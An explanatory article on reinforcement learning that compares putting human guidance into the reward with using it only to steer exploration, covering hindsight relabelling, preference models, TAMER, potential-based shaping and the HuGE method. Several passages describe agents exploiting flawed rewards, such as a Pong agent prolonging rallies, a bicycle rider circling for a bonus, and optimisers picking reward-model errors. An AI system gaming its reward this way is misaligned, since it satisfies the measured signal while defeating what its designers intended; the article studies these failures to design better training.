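# Using cheap, occasional human guidance to steer exploration without training the final policy on it

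## Background: rewards, exploration and learning from reached states

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves by trial and error. The agent acts, observes what happens, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train robots, game-playing programs and language models. People can help the agent by judging how well it is doing or by pointing it toward places worth trying. These two kinds of help are easy to confuse, but a small navigation task shows how they differ.

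*Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) introduces Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), a method that uses people's answers only to steer a robot's exploration. The paper tests it on a simulated task with four rooms laid out two by two. The robot starts in the bottom right room, and its target is just across a wall in the top right room. No door joins those two rooms, so the robot has to go through the bottom left room and then the top left one. It has no map and finds the walls by running into them.

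In this task, the *state* is the information the robot acts on, which is its position (x, y). An *action* is one of nine options: a step in any of eight directions, or no step. A *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state, written π(a | s), and the *final policy* is the one that people keep and use after training ends. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, after which the robot goes back to the start. A *trajectory* is the record of states and actions during an episode. After each step the robot receives a number called a *reward*, and it aims for a large *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come. Later rewards usually count for a little less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the outset if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17,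 so reaching the same reward sooner gives a slightly larger return.

The obvious reward for the four rooms is 1 at the target and 0 everywhere else. As Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023) point out in *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*, a robot with continuous coordinates would almost never hit the exact point, so in practice anywhere within a small distance counts. This reward is easy to write and hard to get wrong, but it gives the robot nothing to learn from early in training. Suppose the robot doesn't reach the target in its first thousand episodes. In one episode it jams itself into a corner, and in another it gets through two doors and stops just short of the third. Both have a return of zero. A learning algorithm makes the actions that preceded higher returns more probable, so it treats the two episodes alike and learns nothing about how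 to reach the target until the robot gets there once by luck.

If the route to the target takes 30 moves, a robot that picks uniformly at random among nine actions has about a 2 in 10²⁹ chance of producing any particular sequence of 30. Many different sequences lead to the target, so the real odds are far better, but they still fall quickly as the route gets longer. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) isolates this effect in a toy problem. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the reward is −1 at every step until the row matches a target row. A standard algorithm (a deep Q-network, which estimates the return that will follow each action) solved the problem only up to 13 bits. At 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows. The paper argues that a bonus for visiting unfamiliar rows doesn't help, because the difficulty is the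 number of rows to try rather than a lack of variety in the rows the agent visits.

### The two jobs of a reward

Torne and colleagues observe that a reward function does two separate things. It defines success by determining which behaviour counts as best, and it directs the search because the agent drifts toward behaviour that has earned reward so far. The target-only reward defines success perfectly but does not direct the search until the agent first reaches the target.

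A common fix is *reward shaping*, which means adding extra reward to speed learning. In the bit-flipping problem, the reward can be minus the squared distance to the target row, so that every correct flip raises it immediately. A similar reward in the four rooms is minus the straight-line distance to the target at each step. With this reward, the robot soon finds the spot in its own room directly beneath the target, against the wall. If that spot is 1 metre from the target, the way round takes 30 steps at an average distance of 8 metres, and an episode lasts 50 steps, then staying at the wall earns a total of −50, while going round and spending the last 20 steps at the target earns −240. A perfect learner would therefore stay at the wall, because the reward meant to guide its search has also changed what counts as success.

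A distance measured along the walkable route would avoid the trap, but the designer would need the map to specify it. The thesis *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the general difficulty that a reward must both let the agent learn efficiently and lead it to the behaviour its designers intended, and these aims often conflict. Andrychowicz and colleagues encountered a version of this problem with a simulated robot arm, where their method worked better with a bare success-or-failure reward than with a shaped one.

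It would therefore be convenient to use a separate signal for each job. Whether an algorithm allows this depends on whether it learns on-policy or off-policy. An on-policy method learns from the actions of the policy it is improving, so that policy has to do its own exploring. An off-policy method can learn about one policy from data produced by something else, such as an older policy, a random one, or a person with a joystick. In *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (2021), one policy explores and is trained on the task reward plus an exploration bonus. A separate policy learns from the same data with the task reward alone, so the bonus never enters its *training objective*, the quantity that training maximises or fits. The drawback of learning off-policy is that it depends on *coverage*, meaning how much of the relevant range of states and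 actions appears in the data. If no trajectory went through the door to the top left room, the algorithm has no evidence about what lies behind it.

### Hindsight relabelling, step by step

An agent can also learn from failed episodes. Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate this with ice hockey. A player shoots and the puck passes to the right of the net. A standard algorithm would learn only that this shot doesn't score. But the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, which is useful to know if the net could be anywhere.

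To use this, the agent needs a *goal-conditioned policy*, a single policy that takes a target state as an extra input, written π(a | s, g), so that it can serve for any target in the building. *Hindsight relabelling* means treating a state that the robot happened to reach as if it had been the goal, so that the attempt becomes a training example. The idea goes back to Leslie Kaelbling in 1993. It is legitimate because, as *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) notes, the commanded goal has no effect on how the environment responds to an action. The goal only affects which actions the robot chooses.

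HuGE builds on the version in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2019). As an example, suppose the four rooms are on a ten-by-ten grid, with the robot at (8, 2) and the target at (8, 8). The robot is told to go to the target but knows nothing yet, so it steps west to (7, 2) and (6, 2), then north to (6, 3). The episode ends there, before the robot has reached the target or even left the room.

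The method pairs each state along the robot's path with every later state and treats the later state as the goal. The action the robot took in the earlier state becomes the correct answer. Each training example also includes the number of steps between the two states, called the horizon.

| State | Goal after relabelling | Horizon | Action to imitate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 2) | (7, 2) | 1 | west |
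| (8, 2) | (6, 2) | 2 | west |
| (8, 2) | (6, 3) | 3 | west |
| (7, 2) | (6, 2) | 1 | west |
| (7, 2) | (6, 3) | 2 | west |
| (6, 2) | (6, 3) | 1 | north |

Four states give six examples. In general, T states give T(T − 1)/2 examples, so an episode with 50 states gives 1,225. None of them required a human label or a reward function.

What remains is ordinary supervised learning, the same kind of fitting that trains an image classifier. The loss is

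L = − Σ log π(a | s, g, h),

where the sum runs over all the examples and h is the horizon. It is small when the policy gives high probability to the actions in the last column. An untrained policy that spreads its probability evenly over nine actions has a loss of 2.20 per example (using natural logarithms), or 13.2 for the six. If training raises the probability of each listed action to 0.9, the total drops to 0.63.

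In one row of the table, the robot takes three steps to get from (8, 2) to (6, 3), although it could have done so in two by moving diagonally. The row is still a valid example under the definition of success that Ghosh and colleagues use. They maximize the probability of being at the goal when the episode ends, and give no credit for arriving early. Every trajectory, however indirect, therefore counts as a valid demonstration of how to reach the places it reached. If slow routes were penalized, some relabelled examples would contain suboptimal actions.

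This whole procedure, called goal-conditioned supervised learning, runs in a loop. Each time, the algorithm picks a goal from the set the robot should eventually master, runs the current policy toward it, relabels the trajectory, adds the new examples to the old ones, and fits the policy to all of them. HuGE keeps the relabelling and the fitting, though its policy doesn't take the horizon as an input. To gather data, the robot in HuGE returns to a place it has already visited, which people's answers help to pick, and explores at random from there instead of heading straight for the sampled goal.

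Hindsight relabelling also works with algorithms that estimate returns. The agent stores each step twice, once with the original goal and once with a goal it reached, and recomputes the reward for the substitute goal. This requires an off-policy learner, because the robot would have acted differently if it had been given the substitute goal. On the bit-flipping problem, relabelling let the same deep Q-network solve problems of up to 50 bits, compared with 13 without it.

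However, all six examples above are about the bottom right room. Training on them makes the robot slightly better at getting around a room it was already in. Whether it ever sees the target depends on how well the policy extrapolates to goals it has never reached, and Torne and colleagues describe this extrapolation as unreliable. Relabelling defines success and provides a training objective that needs no human judgement, but it leaves the search mostly to chance.

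### Turning comparisons into scores

A person looking at the floor plan could direct the search in seconds. Asking them for numerical scores would work poorly, because few people could say whether a position is worth 0.3 or 0.4. Comparisons are often easier and more reliable than scores, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning. In HuGE, the person sees two states and the goal, and clicks on the state that looks closer to the goal.

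The usual way to turn such clicks into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each item has a hidden positive strength, and the probability that a judge prefers item i to item j is i's strength divided by the sum of the two. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows the common next step, which is to write each strength as an exponential so that the underlying score can be any number. For distances it is natural to let a lower score mean closer to the goal. If d(A) and d(B) are the scores of two states, then

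P(A judged closer than B) = e^(−d(A)) / (e^(−d(A)) + e^(−d(B))) = 1 / (1 + e^(d(A) − d(B))).

Let A be the doorway from the top left room into the target room, and let B be the tempting spot against the wall in the starting room. Suppose the model currently has d(A) = 1 and d(B) = 3. The difference is 2, so the formula gives a probability of 0.88 that a person will pick A.

Training compares this prediction with the person's click. If the person picks A, the loss is −log 0.88, or 0.13, and a gradient step of size one lowers A's score by 0.12 and raises B's by the same amount. If the person picks B, perhaps because they looked at the straight-line distance and missed the wall, the loss is 2.13, and a step of the same size raises A's score by 0.88 and lowers B's by 0.88. An unexpected answer therefore changes the scores much more than an expected one. Over many answers these changes balance,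 and if 88 people in 100 choose A, the scores settle about 2 apart. The model thus uses disagreement to estimate the size of the gap, which is sensible when people err at random but less so when they all miss the same wall.

Only differences between scores affect the predictions. Adding 10 to both scores leaves every probability unchanged, so a score of 3 doesn't mean 3 units of anything. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends testing such a model on comparisons held back from training and on the behaviour it leads to, without treating the raw score as an absolute measurement.

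Balsells and colleagues write the formula with minus signs, as above. Torne and colleagues write it without them, while stating that closer states should have smaller scores. The two papers agree only if "s₁ > s₂" in Torne and colleagues' version means that s₁ is *farther* from the goal.

In practice a neural network computes the score from the state and the goal, so it can also score states that nobody has compared. In HuGE this network is the *goal selector*, and the robot uses it to choose which visited state to return to before exploring further. An earlier and much better known use of the same fitting procedure is in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), where Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips of an agent's behaviour, fitted a Bradley–Terry model to their choices, and had the agent maximise the resulting score as its reward.

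Besides comparisons, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) surveys human help in the form of live ratings of single actions, choices of intermediate goals, records of where a person looks, and demonstrations that show the states but not the actions. Much of this takes less effort to give than a full demonstration, and people can often judge how well a task is done even if they couldn't do it themselves. Here, *guidance signal* means any such information about which states or actions are promising, whether it comes directly from people or from a model trained on their answers.

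In the four-rooms example, a few hundred human clicks have produced a score for every position on the floor. An engineer could use this score in two ways. One is to make it the reward, but then the people who clicked define success, and their mistakes, such as overlooking walls, become part of that definition. The other is to use the score only to decide where the robot explores next, and train the final policy on reaching goals.

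## The case for putting human guidance into the reward

Success is easy to define for the four-rooms robot, because a few lines of code can check whether it is near the target. Many tasks have no such check. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. Nobody knows how to compute whether a table is clean from a robot's sensors, and rewarding a rough approximation often leads to behaviour that scores well but satisfies no one. A person can still recognise a clean table. If an engineer used that person's judgement only to steer exploration, the final policy would have no reward to train on, so in such tasks the judgement has to be the reward.

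Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, land upright and flip again without writing a formula for a good backflip. Instead, they compared 900 pairs of short clips of the robot, which took less than an hour.

Unlike the target-only reward in the four rooms, a reward built from human judgement also lets the agent learn from every step, because a person can tell when one failed attempt was better than another.

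### TAMER: maximising approval

Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced an early version of this idea in 2009 under the name TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A trainer watches the agent and reacts to its actions with approval, disapproval or neither, which Zhang and colleagues write as +1, −1 and 0. The agent gets no other reward. It fits a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the trainer's reaction to action a in state s, and then picks the action with the highest prediction:

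π(s) = argmaxₐ Ĥ(s, a).

TAMER also has a component that deals with the short delay between an action and a person's reaction to it. *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019) calls this component the credit assigner.

A TAMER agent looks only one step ahead, which would be a poor idea with an ordinary reward. *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) explains that TAMER assumes the trainer has already taken the long term into account. For example, a trainer who knows the floor plan of the four rooms approves of a first step west even though it takes the robot away from the target, and the robot can follow that approval without planning.

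*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a later variant, VI-TAMER, that plans ahead by adding up predicted future approval with a discount factor close to 1. This creates a risk that the one-step version doesn't have. A trainer who approves of every step on the way to a door unintentionally gives the agent a reason to walk to the door over and over again.

*Deep TAMER* (2017) replaced the original TAMER's simple model of approval with a deep neural network and tested it on the Atari game Bowling. Nine people each trained an agent, and 15 minutes was enough to produce a successful one. Most of the agents went on to outscore their trainers, so the trainer's own skill doesn't limit the agent's.

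Human approval may not behave like a fixed reward function. Trainers tend to praise a beginner's mediocre move but ignore the same move once the beginner has improved. An alternative method, COACH (2017), therefore treats feedback as a judgement of how much better an action is than what the agent currently does. Zhang and colleagues report that, in tests with artificial feedback, whether either kind of algorithm converged depended critically on whether the feedback matched its assumption.

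### Rewards learned from comparisons

TAMER needs a person to watch the agent learn, which is impractical when the agent needs thousands of hours of practice. Christiano and colleagues avoided this by running three processes in parallel. The policy acts and learns from a predicted reward, r̂. People compare pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour. Supervised learning refits r̂ to all the comparisons so far.

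The fit uses the Bradley–Terry model, but here a higher score is better, and a clip's score is the sum of the predicted rewards at its steps. People judge a clip as a whole, and the fit divides the credit among its steps. This gives a reward for every step, including steps in episodes that nobody watched. The model also assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

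On a set of simulated robot tasks, training on a reward learned from 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, and the results were more mixed. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. At US minimum wage, 5,000 comparisons cost about $36, compared with about $25 for the computing.

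In some cases the learned reward worked better than the true one. In the driving game Enduro, an agent exploring at random rarely manages to pass another car, so it gets little feedback from the game's score. The human judges tended to favour any progress toward passing a car, and the agent trained on their preferences did better than one trained by a similar algorithm on the real score. Human judgement both set the training objective and guided exploration, and it guided exploration better than the game's score did. Developers later applied the same approach to language models. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the learned reward for these models as a single number for an entire response.

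### How an optimiser exploits a learned reward

The main difficulty is that the agent maximises its score from a model of people's judgement, and the model is wrong in places. Suppose 1,000 behaviours are equally good, and the model's score for each has a normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The largest of the 1,000 errors will be about 3.2 on average. An optimiser that picks the highest score therefore picks the behaviour with the largest error, and that error tends to grow as the optimiser searches through more behaviours.

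Mistakes are worse when people share them. If most people overlook the wall in the four rooms, the learned reward has a false peak at the spot beneath the target, and the robot can get stuck there, as it would if its reward were straight-line distance. Collecting more clicks from the same people would only make the model more confident about the peak.

This can happen even when the labels are correct. In one test, Christiano and colleagues took all the comparisons from early in training and labelled them synthetically, using the game's real score. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. The comparisons covered only a beginner's play, and the agent had moved on to situations where nobody had checked the reward model. Collecting labels throughout training helped, because people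 could see the new behaviour and mark it down. But the quality of the reward still depends on people continuing to give labels and noticing what is wrong.

### Potential-based shaping

When the task does have a reliable reward, designers can add people's judgement to it as a bonus. An arbitrary bonus is risky. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle rider for making progress toward a goal, and it learned to ride in circles and collect the bonus on every lap. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of bonus that prevents this.

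First, someone assigns a number Φ(s), called the *potential*, to each state. It should be higher in more promising states, so a model trained on human comparisons could supply it. The bonus for moving from s to s' is then

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. The agent trains on the task reward plus F. For a trajectory through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to

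[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel. The second also contributes γ²Φ(s₂), which cancels with the third, and so on down the line. After T steps only the two ends of this *telescoping* sum are left:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the task goes on forever and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. If the task ends, setting the potential of every terminal state to zero removes that term. In both cases the total bonus is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount, so whichever policy was best before is still best.

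A task with three states shows the difference. The agent starts at A and can move to B. From B it can go back to A or on to the goal G, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9. An engineer who wants to encourage progress adds an ordinary bonus of 0.5 for every move from A to B. Going straight to the goal now gives a return of 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. Moving between A and B forever gives 0.5 on every other step, for a discounted total of 0.5 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.63, so the best policy never reaches the goal.

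Now suppose the engineer sets Φ(B) = 0.5 and gives A and G a potential of zero. Moving from A to B gives a bonus of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and moving from B to either A or G gives a bonus of −0.5. One trip round the loop earns 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0. The direct route earns 0.45 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.9, the same as without any bonus.

| Behaviour | Task reward only | With ordinary bonus | With potential-based bonus |
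|---|---|---|---|
| A to B to G | 0.90 | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| A to B to A, forever | 0 | 2.63 | 0 |

The agent still gets 0.45 for its first step in the right direction, long before it has seen the goal, but it loses the bonus later. Bahrpeyma cites a 2003 result by Eric Wiewiora for agents that keep a table of value estimates and mostly take the action with the highest one. For these agents, potential-based shaping is equivalent to starting the table at Φ(s) instead of zero. The human judgement becomes a first guess, which experience then corrects. Potential-based shaping is formally part of the reward, but it leaves the definition of success unchanged and affects only how the agent learns to achieve it.

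The theorem only partly answers the original problem. It preserves the best policy for the task reward, so it helps only when there is a suitable task reward, and the backflip had none. It also doesn't guarantee faster learning. A potential that doesn't account for the wall can waste much of the robot's time before the task reward overrides it.

The potential changes during training because people keep giving new answers. The potential terms still cancel if each bonus uses the old state's potential from when the agent left it and the new state's potential from when the agent arrived. They no longer cancel if an algorithm stores old steps and later updates only the new state's potential. Bahrpeyma reports a 2025 finding that adding a constant to the potential can noticeably improve learning in deep networks, although in theory the constant makes no difference.

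### Advice about actions

People often give advice that doesn't fit a potential over states, such as "turn left here", which is about an action. Potentials can cover actions too, with F = γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a), but the total bonus then depends on the first action as well as the starting state. The agent has to add Φ(s, a) back to its value estimates when it chooses an action, or the advice will distort the choice.

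There is also the problem of where such a potential would come from. In 2015 Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to turn any advice into one. The agent learns a potential that satisfies

Φ(s, a) = −advice(s, a) + γΦ(s', a').

Rearranging this gives γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a) = advice(s, a), so once the potential settles, the bonus equals the advice. The method appeared to make arbitrary advice safe. According to its proof, the agent only needed to correct for the potential's initial value, which was zero, so no correction seemed necessary.

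*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), which Harutyunyan co-wrote, identifies the mistake. If the sum starts at time t, −Φ at time t remains after the cancellation, so the agent has to correct for the current potential. The initial value is the right correction only for the first step of training. The researchers tested this on a grid of four squares, with advice that pointed away from the goal. The agent using the 2015 method never learned the shortest route, even with much more random exploration.

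Adding the correct term fixed that, but even with good advice, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Positive advice makes the potential increasingly negative. The correction uses the latest, most negative value, while the agent has already learned from bonuses based on earlier, less negative values. The correction therefore subtracts more than the bonus added, which discourages the advised actions.

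The paper's own method, *policy-invariant explicit shaping* (PIES), keeps the advice out of the reward. The agent learns its usual value estimates Q(s, a) from the task reward alone. Separately, it learns A(s, a), the long-run value of following the advice. It then picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + ξA(s, a),

where the weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. Suppose the task values of left and right are 0.2 and 0.5, and the advice values are 0.6 and 0. At first the agent goes left, by 0.8 to 0.5. Once ξ drops below 0.5, it goes right. That takes a little over 25 episodes if C is 50, and three if C is 5.

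PIES learned the four-square task even with the bad advice, and good advice sped up learning on a 20-by-20 grid and on a pole-balancing task. These were small tests with scripted advice. Behboudian and colleagues chose C to suit the advice, using 50 for the good advice and 5 for the bad on the small grid. Someone who doesn't know how good the advice is would have to guess C. The advice also changes only which action the agent tries, so PIES is an example of action biasing and rather weak evidence for putting guidance into the reward.

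Fading guidance out can also hurt performance. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapted PIES to the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are so rare that an agent usually needs a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places. The adapted method faded this bonus to zero over the first half of training. The agent did well at first, but its score fell quickly as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. A method that kept the bonus but subtracted it all at the end of each episode did even worse and never scored. Undoing an early bonus at the end means dividing it by the discount factor once for every step in between. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, the penalty for a bonus given at the start would be about 23,000 times that bonus.

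Their alternative, *action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping* (ADOPS), adjusts the bonus only when it would change the ranking of actions. The agent keeps separate value estimates for the task reward and the bonus. If an action looks worse than the current policy on the task reward alone, ADOPS lowers the bonus just enough that the action still looks worse overall. If the action looks at least as good, ADOPS raises the bonus where needed so that it still looks at least as good overall. Unlike potential-based shaping, this allows the total bonus to depend on what the agent does.

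The proof assumes accurate value estimates and a learning algorithm that never settles on a policy if changing one action in one state would clearly improve it. Value estimates are poor early in training, so Forbes and colleagues also tried phasing the correction in gradually. Over 20 runs, that version beat both PIES and the plain novelty bonus. They didn't test human advice, which may fail in different ways from a novelty bonus.

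### Using the same preferences twice

Two recent methods use preferences both in the training objective and to direct exploration. *Preference-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents LOPE, which keeps the eight most preferred trajectories so far instead of training a separate reward model. It updates the policy in two steps. The first increases the return from the environment's own reward. The second moves the policy toward visiting the same states as the preferred trajectories, using a shaped reward based on the distance between the policy's state visits and theirs.

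In one test, the agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a treasure in a 26-by-36 grid, with no reward until it reached the treasure. It never found the treasure without the preference step, and with that step alone it found the treasure but learned the best route slowly. In a maze with a simulated four-legged robot, LOPE learned to reach the goal, while PEBBLE, a method that learns a reward from preferences, never received a positive reward.

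The preferences in these experiments came from rules about waypoints, such as whether the agent had picked up the key. Collecting them from people could be laborious, because they would have to compare each new trajectory with all eight in the collection, or 80 comparisons for ten new trajectories. LOPE's theoretical guarantee also assumes that the preferred trajectories point to better actions than the current policy takes. If people consistently prefer trajectories that lead to a dead end, that assumption fails and the second step pulls the policy toward the dead end.

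*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) learns a reward from human comparisons of clips and adds an exploration bonus to it. The bonus is large for hand positions that are common in the preference data but rare in the robot's own experience. If two positions are equally common in the preference data but the robot has visited one ten times as often, the raw score behind the bonus is a tenth as large for the more visited position. The bonus fades during training. SENIOR also selects clips that show clear movement in different directions, since people find these easier to compare.

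On six simulated tasks, such as opening a door or a window, two versions of SENIOR reached average success rates of 97% and 86%, compared with 53% to 70% for five existing methods. Removing either the exploration bonus or the clip selection made learning less efficient, though each part on its own still beat the underlying method. The advantage mostly carried over to a physical robot arm, which opened a box in 90% of 20 attempts with SENIOR and 55% with the best alternative.

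A script with access to the true reward supplied all the labels in the simulated comparison. Success dropped sharply when Ni and colleagues made 10% of the labels wrong in a test of the clip selection on two tasks. Wang and colleagues likewise got their best results with no wrong labels. SENIOR's exploration bonus fades, but the reward learned from preferences stays in the training objective to the end, so the final policy is trained to maximise that reward, including any errors still in it.

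## The case for using guidance only to direct exploration

A policy can't learn to exploit errors in people's answers if its training objective never includes those answers. Torne and colleagues argue that the answers can still help a robot a great deal by steering its exploration.

The argument starts from the fact that a robot can learn from poor behaviour. Relabelling turned a trajectory that never left the starting room into six valid examples, and an off-policy learner can make similar use of a random policy's data. The guidance that directs exploration can therefore be wrong quite often without invalidating the data.

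A rough signal is therefore good enough to choose what to try. Suppose the robot has visited 100 places, and only one, just below the door to the top left room, is close enough for random steps to carry it through. From there, it gets through in one episode out of ten. If the robot picks places uniformly at random, it needs 1,000 episodes on average to get through the door. If people's answers raise the chance of picking the right place from 1% to 10%, it needs 100, although it still goes to a wrong place nine times out of ten. If misleading answers lower the chance to 0.5%, it needs 2,000.

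The robot then learns from these episodes through a separate objective, which fits the policy to the actions that led to the states the robot reached. The loss does not include people's scores. If people overlook the wall and rate the spot beneath the target as promising, the robot visits that spot too often and becomes very good at getting there. But it learns to reach that spot as one destination among many, and training never treats standing at the wall as a partial success at reaching the target.

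Mistakes in the guidance therefore slow training but need not change what the robot finally learns. Torne and colleagues expect the policy to converge to the optimal one even if the answers are wrong or missing, only more slowly. This requires that every useful place keep some chance of being selected and that training go on for long enough. If training is limited, the delay can lead to a worse policy. In the example, a robot limited to 500 episodes would fail to get through the door less than 1% of the time with the helpful answers, but 78% of the time with the misleading ones.

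Using human answers only to steer exploration also makes less work for people. A learned reward needs fresh labels throughout training, but when the answers only steer exploration, the robot can keep practising while nobody is answering. A late answer is still useful if it concerns a place the robot might go back to. The people answering don't need to know the best way to do the task or agree with each other.

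The drawback is that the task needs some other definition of success, which the backflip didn't have. HuGE handles tasks in which success means ending the episode in a particular state.

### Action biasing and control sharing

The idea is older than HuGE. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, looked for ways to combine a trainer's approval with an agent's existing task reward. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a task with states, actions and rewards.) They considered the two signals complementary. Approval arrives within moments and indicates whether a particular action was good, but trainers make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards. The task reward is rare and late, but it is correct because it defines the task.

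Knox and Stone first had people train a TAMER model, Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the trainer's approval of an action. They then tried eight ways of using it in an agent that learns value estimates Q(s, a) from the task reward. Two of the eight affect only which action the agent tries, and these later received the names action biasing and control sharing. In *action biasing*, the agent picks the action with the highest

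Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a),

where β is a weight. In *control sharing*, the agent takes the trainer's favourite action, the one with the highest Ĥ, with probability β, and otherwise chooses as it normally would. In both cases it updates Q from the task reward alone. PIES is a later variant of action biasing that replaces the predicted approval with the long-run value of following the advice.

Action biasing is gentler than control sharing. Suppose the agent has learned values of 0.9 and 0.1 for two actions, the trainer's model scores them 0 and 1, and β is 0.5. Action biasing compares 0.9 with 0.6 (0.1 + 0.5 × 1) and keeps the first action. Control sharing takes the second action at least half the time, however low its learned value.

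The weight β has to shrink over time, because an agent that kept adding βĤ forever would keep acting on the trainer's mistakes. In the 2010 tests, β shrank by 2% after each episode, so it halved in about 34 episodes and was almost zero after 500.

Knox and Stone tested the methods on mountain car, in which a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to build up enough speed to climb one. They used the models of two trainers, one about average among 19 and the other the best. With both models, action biasing earned the most reward over the whole run, followed by control sharing. An agent that added the approval to its reward, with a fading weight, also beat the agent that learned alone. Turning the approval into a potential over states had little effect. Knox and Stone suggest that a trainer's approval mostly reflects how the actions available in one state compare and contains little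 information about which states are better.

Guidance helped much more when the agent's initial value estimates were low. Engineers often set them too high on purpose, so that every untried action looks attractive. The estimate for each action then falls as the agent tries it. If a trainer steers the agent toward good actions, the estimates for those actions fall first, and the untried bad actions start to look better by comparison. The benefit of guiding exploration therefore depends partly on how the agent explores on its own.

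In a follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) compared four of the methods on mountain car and on balancing a pole on a cart. They tested whether each method beat both an agent that learned alone and an agent that only followed the trainer, over the whole run and at the end of it. Action biasing and control sharing beat both agents on both measures in both tasks. Adding approval to the reward made no significant difference to pole balancing, even at the best weight they tried. The fourth method, which adds approval to the value estimates both when choosing actions and when updating the estimates, performed between these. Knox and Stone concluded that a method did better the more directly it affected the choice of action, and worse the more it affected the learning update. They describe the trainer's model as "guidance but not an objective",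 which is close to the claim Torne and colleagues made eleven years later.

In the same paper, a trainer can also step in while the agent is learning. A single fading weight no longer works, because the trainer may return late in the learning process or may care about only one part of the task. Instead, the agent records the states where it recently received training. The weight β is high in similar states and low elsewhere, and it decays when the trainer stops. Action biasing and control sharing again beat the agent that learned alone, but this is weak evidence because each condition had only three runs and the trainer was one of the researchers.

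In their review of ways to learn from human feedback, *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, Poole and Lee (2021) describe DQN-TAMER, a deep-learning version of action biasing. It uses neural networks for both Q and Ĥ and reduces the weight on Ĥ over time. It learned slightly faster than either part alone in simple grid worlds, though the feedback was simulated. Poole and Lee also warn that the earlier results may depend on the trainer and the task, and that mountain car and pole balancing are much simpler than most practical problems.

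### Dynamical distance learning

Action biasing needs a task reward, and its trainers judge one action at a time. People can also guide a robot by choosing a state for it to reach. *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues, 2019) presents a method called DDL that works this way. A person looks at a handful of final states from recent episodes and clicks on the one closest to what they want. That state becomes the robot's goal until the person is asked again.

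Sending a robot back to a place it has already reached can help it find new ones. A robot that adds random steps to its usual behaviour mostly explores near its starting point. If it first travels quickly to a distant place it knows, it can spend the rest of the episode exploring from there. Some of the places it finds will be a little closer to what the person wants, and the person can pick one of those as the next destination.

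The robot learns distances to the goal from its own experience. It trains a network to predict the number of steps between two states from the same trajectory. If the robot was at (7, 2) on step 3 and at (6, 3) on step 5, the training target is 2. These distances account for walls because the robot had to walk around them. The reward at each step is minus the predicted distance to the chosen goal, and an off-policy algorithm trains the policy to maximise total reward.

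The predicted distances have a flaw. Hartikainen and colleagues illustrate it with a choice between a two-step route that sometimes ends in a trap and a three-step route that always works. The network is trained only on trajectories that contain both the start and the goal, so failures don't affect its predictions. It predicts a shorter distance for the risky route even if that route fails 99 times out of 100. Adding up the distances over a whole episode reduces the problem, because a trapped robot stays far from the goal and keeps losing reward. On a simulated valve-turning task, a policy that moved to the state with the lowest predicted distance failed to learn, while one that added up distances succeeded. The simulation had no randomness, though, and Hartikainen and colleagues say they don't fully understand why adding up distances helped there too.

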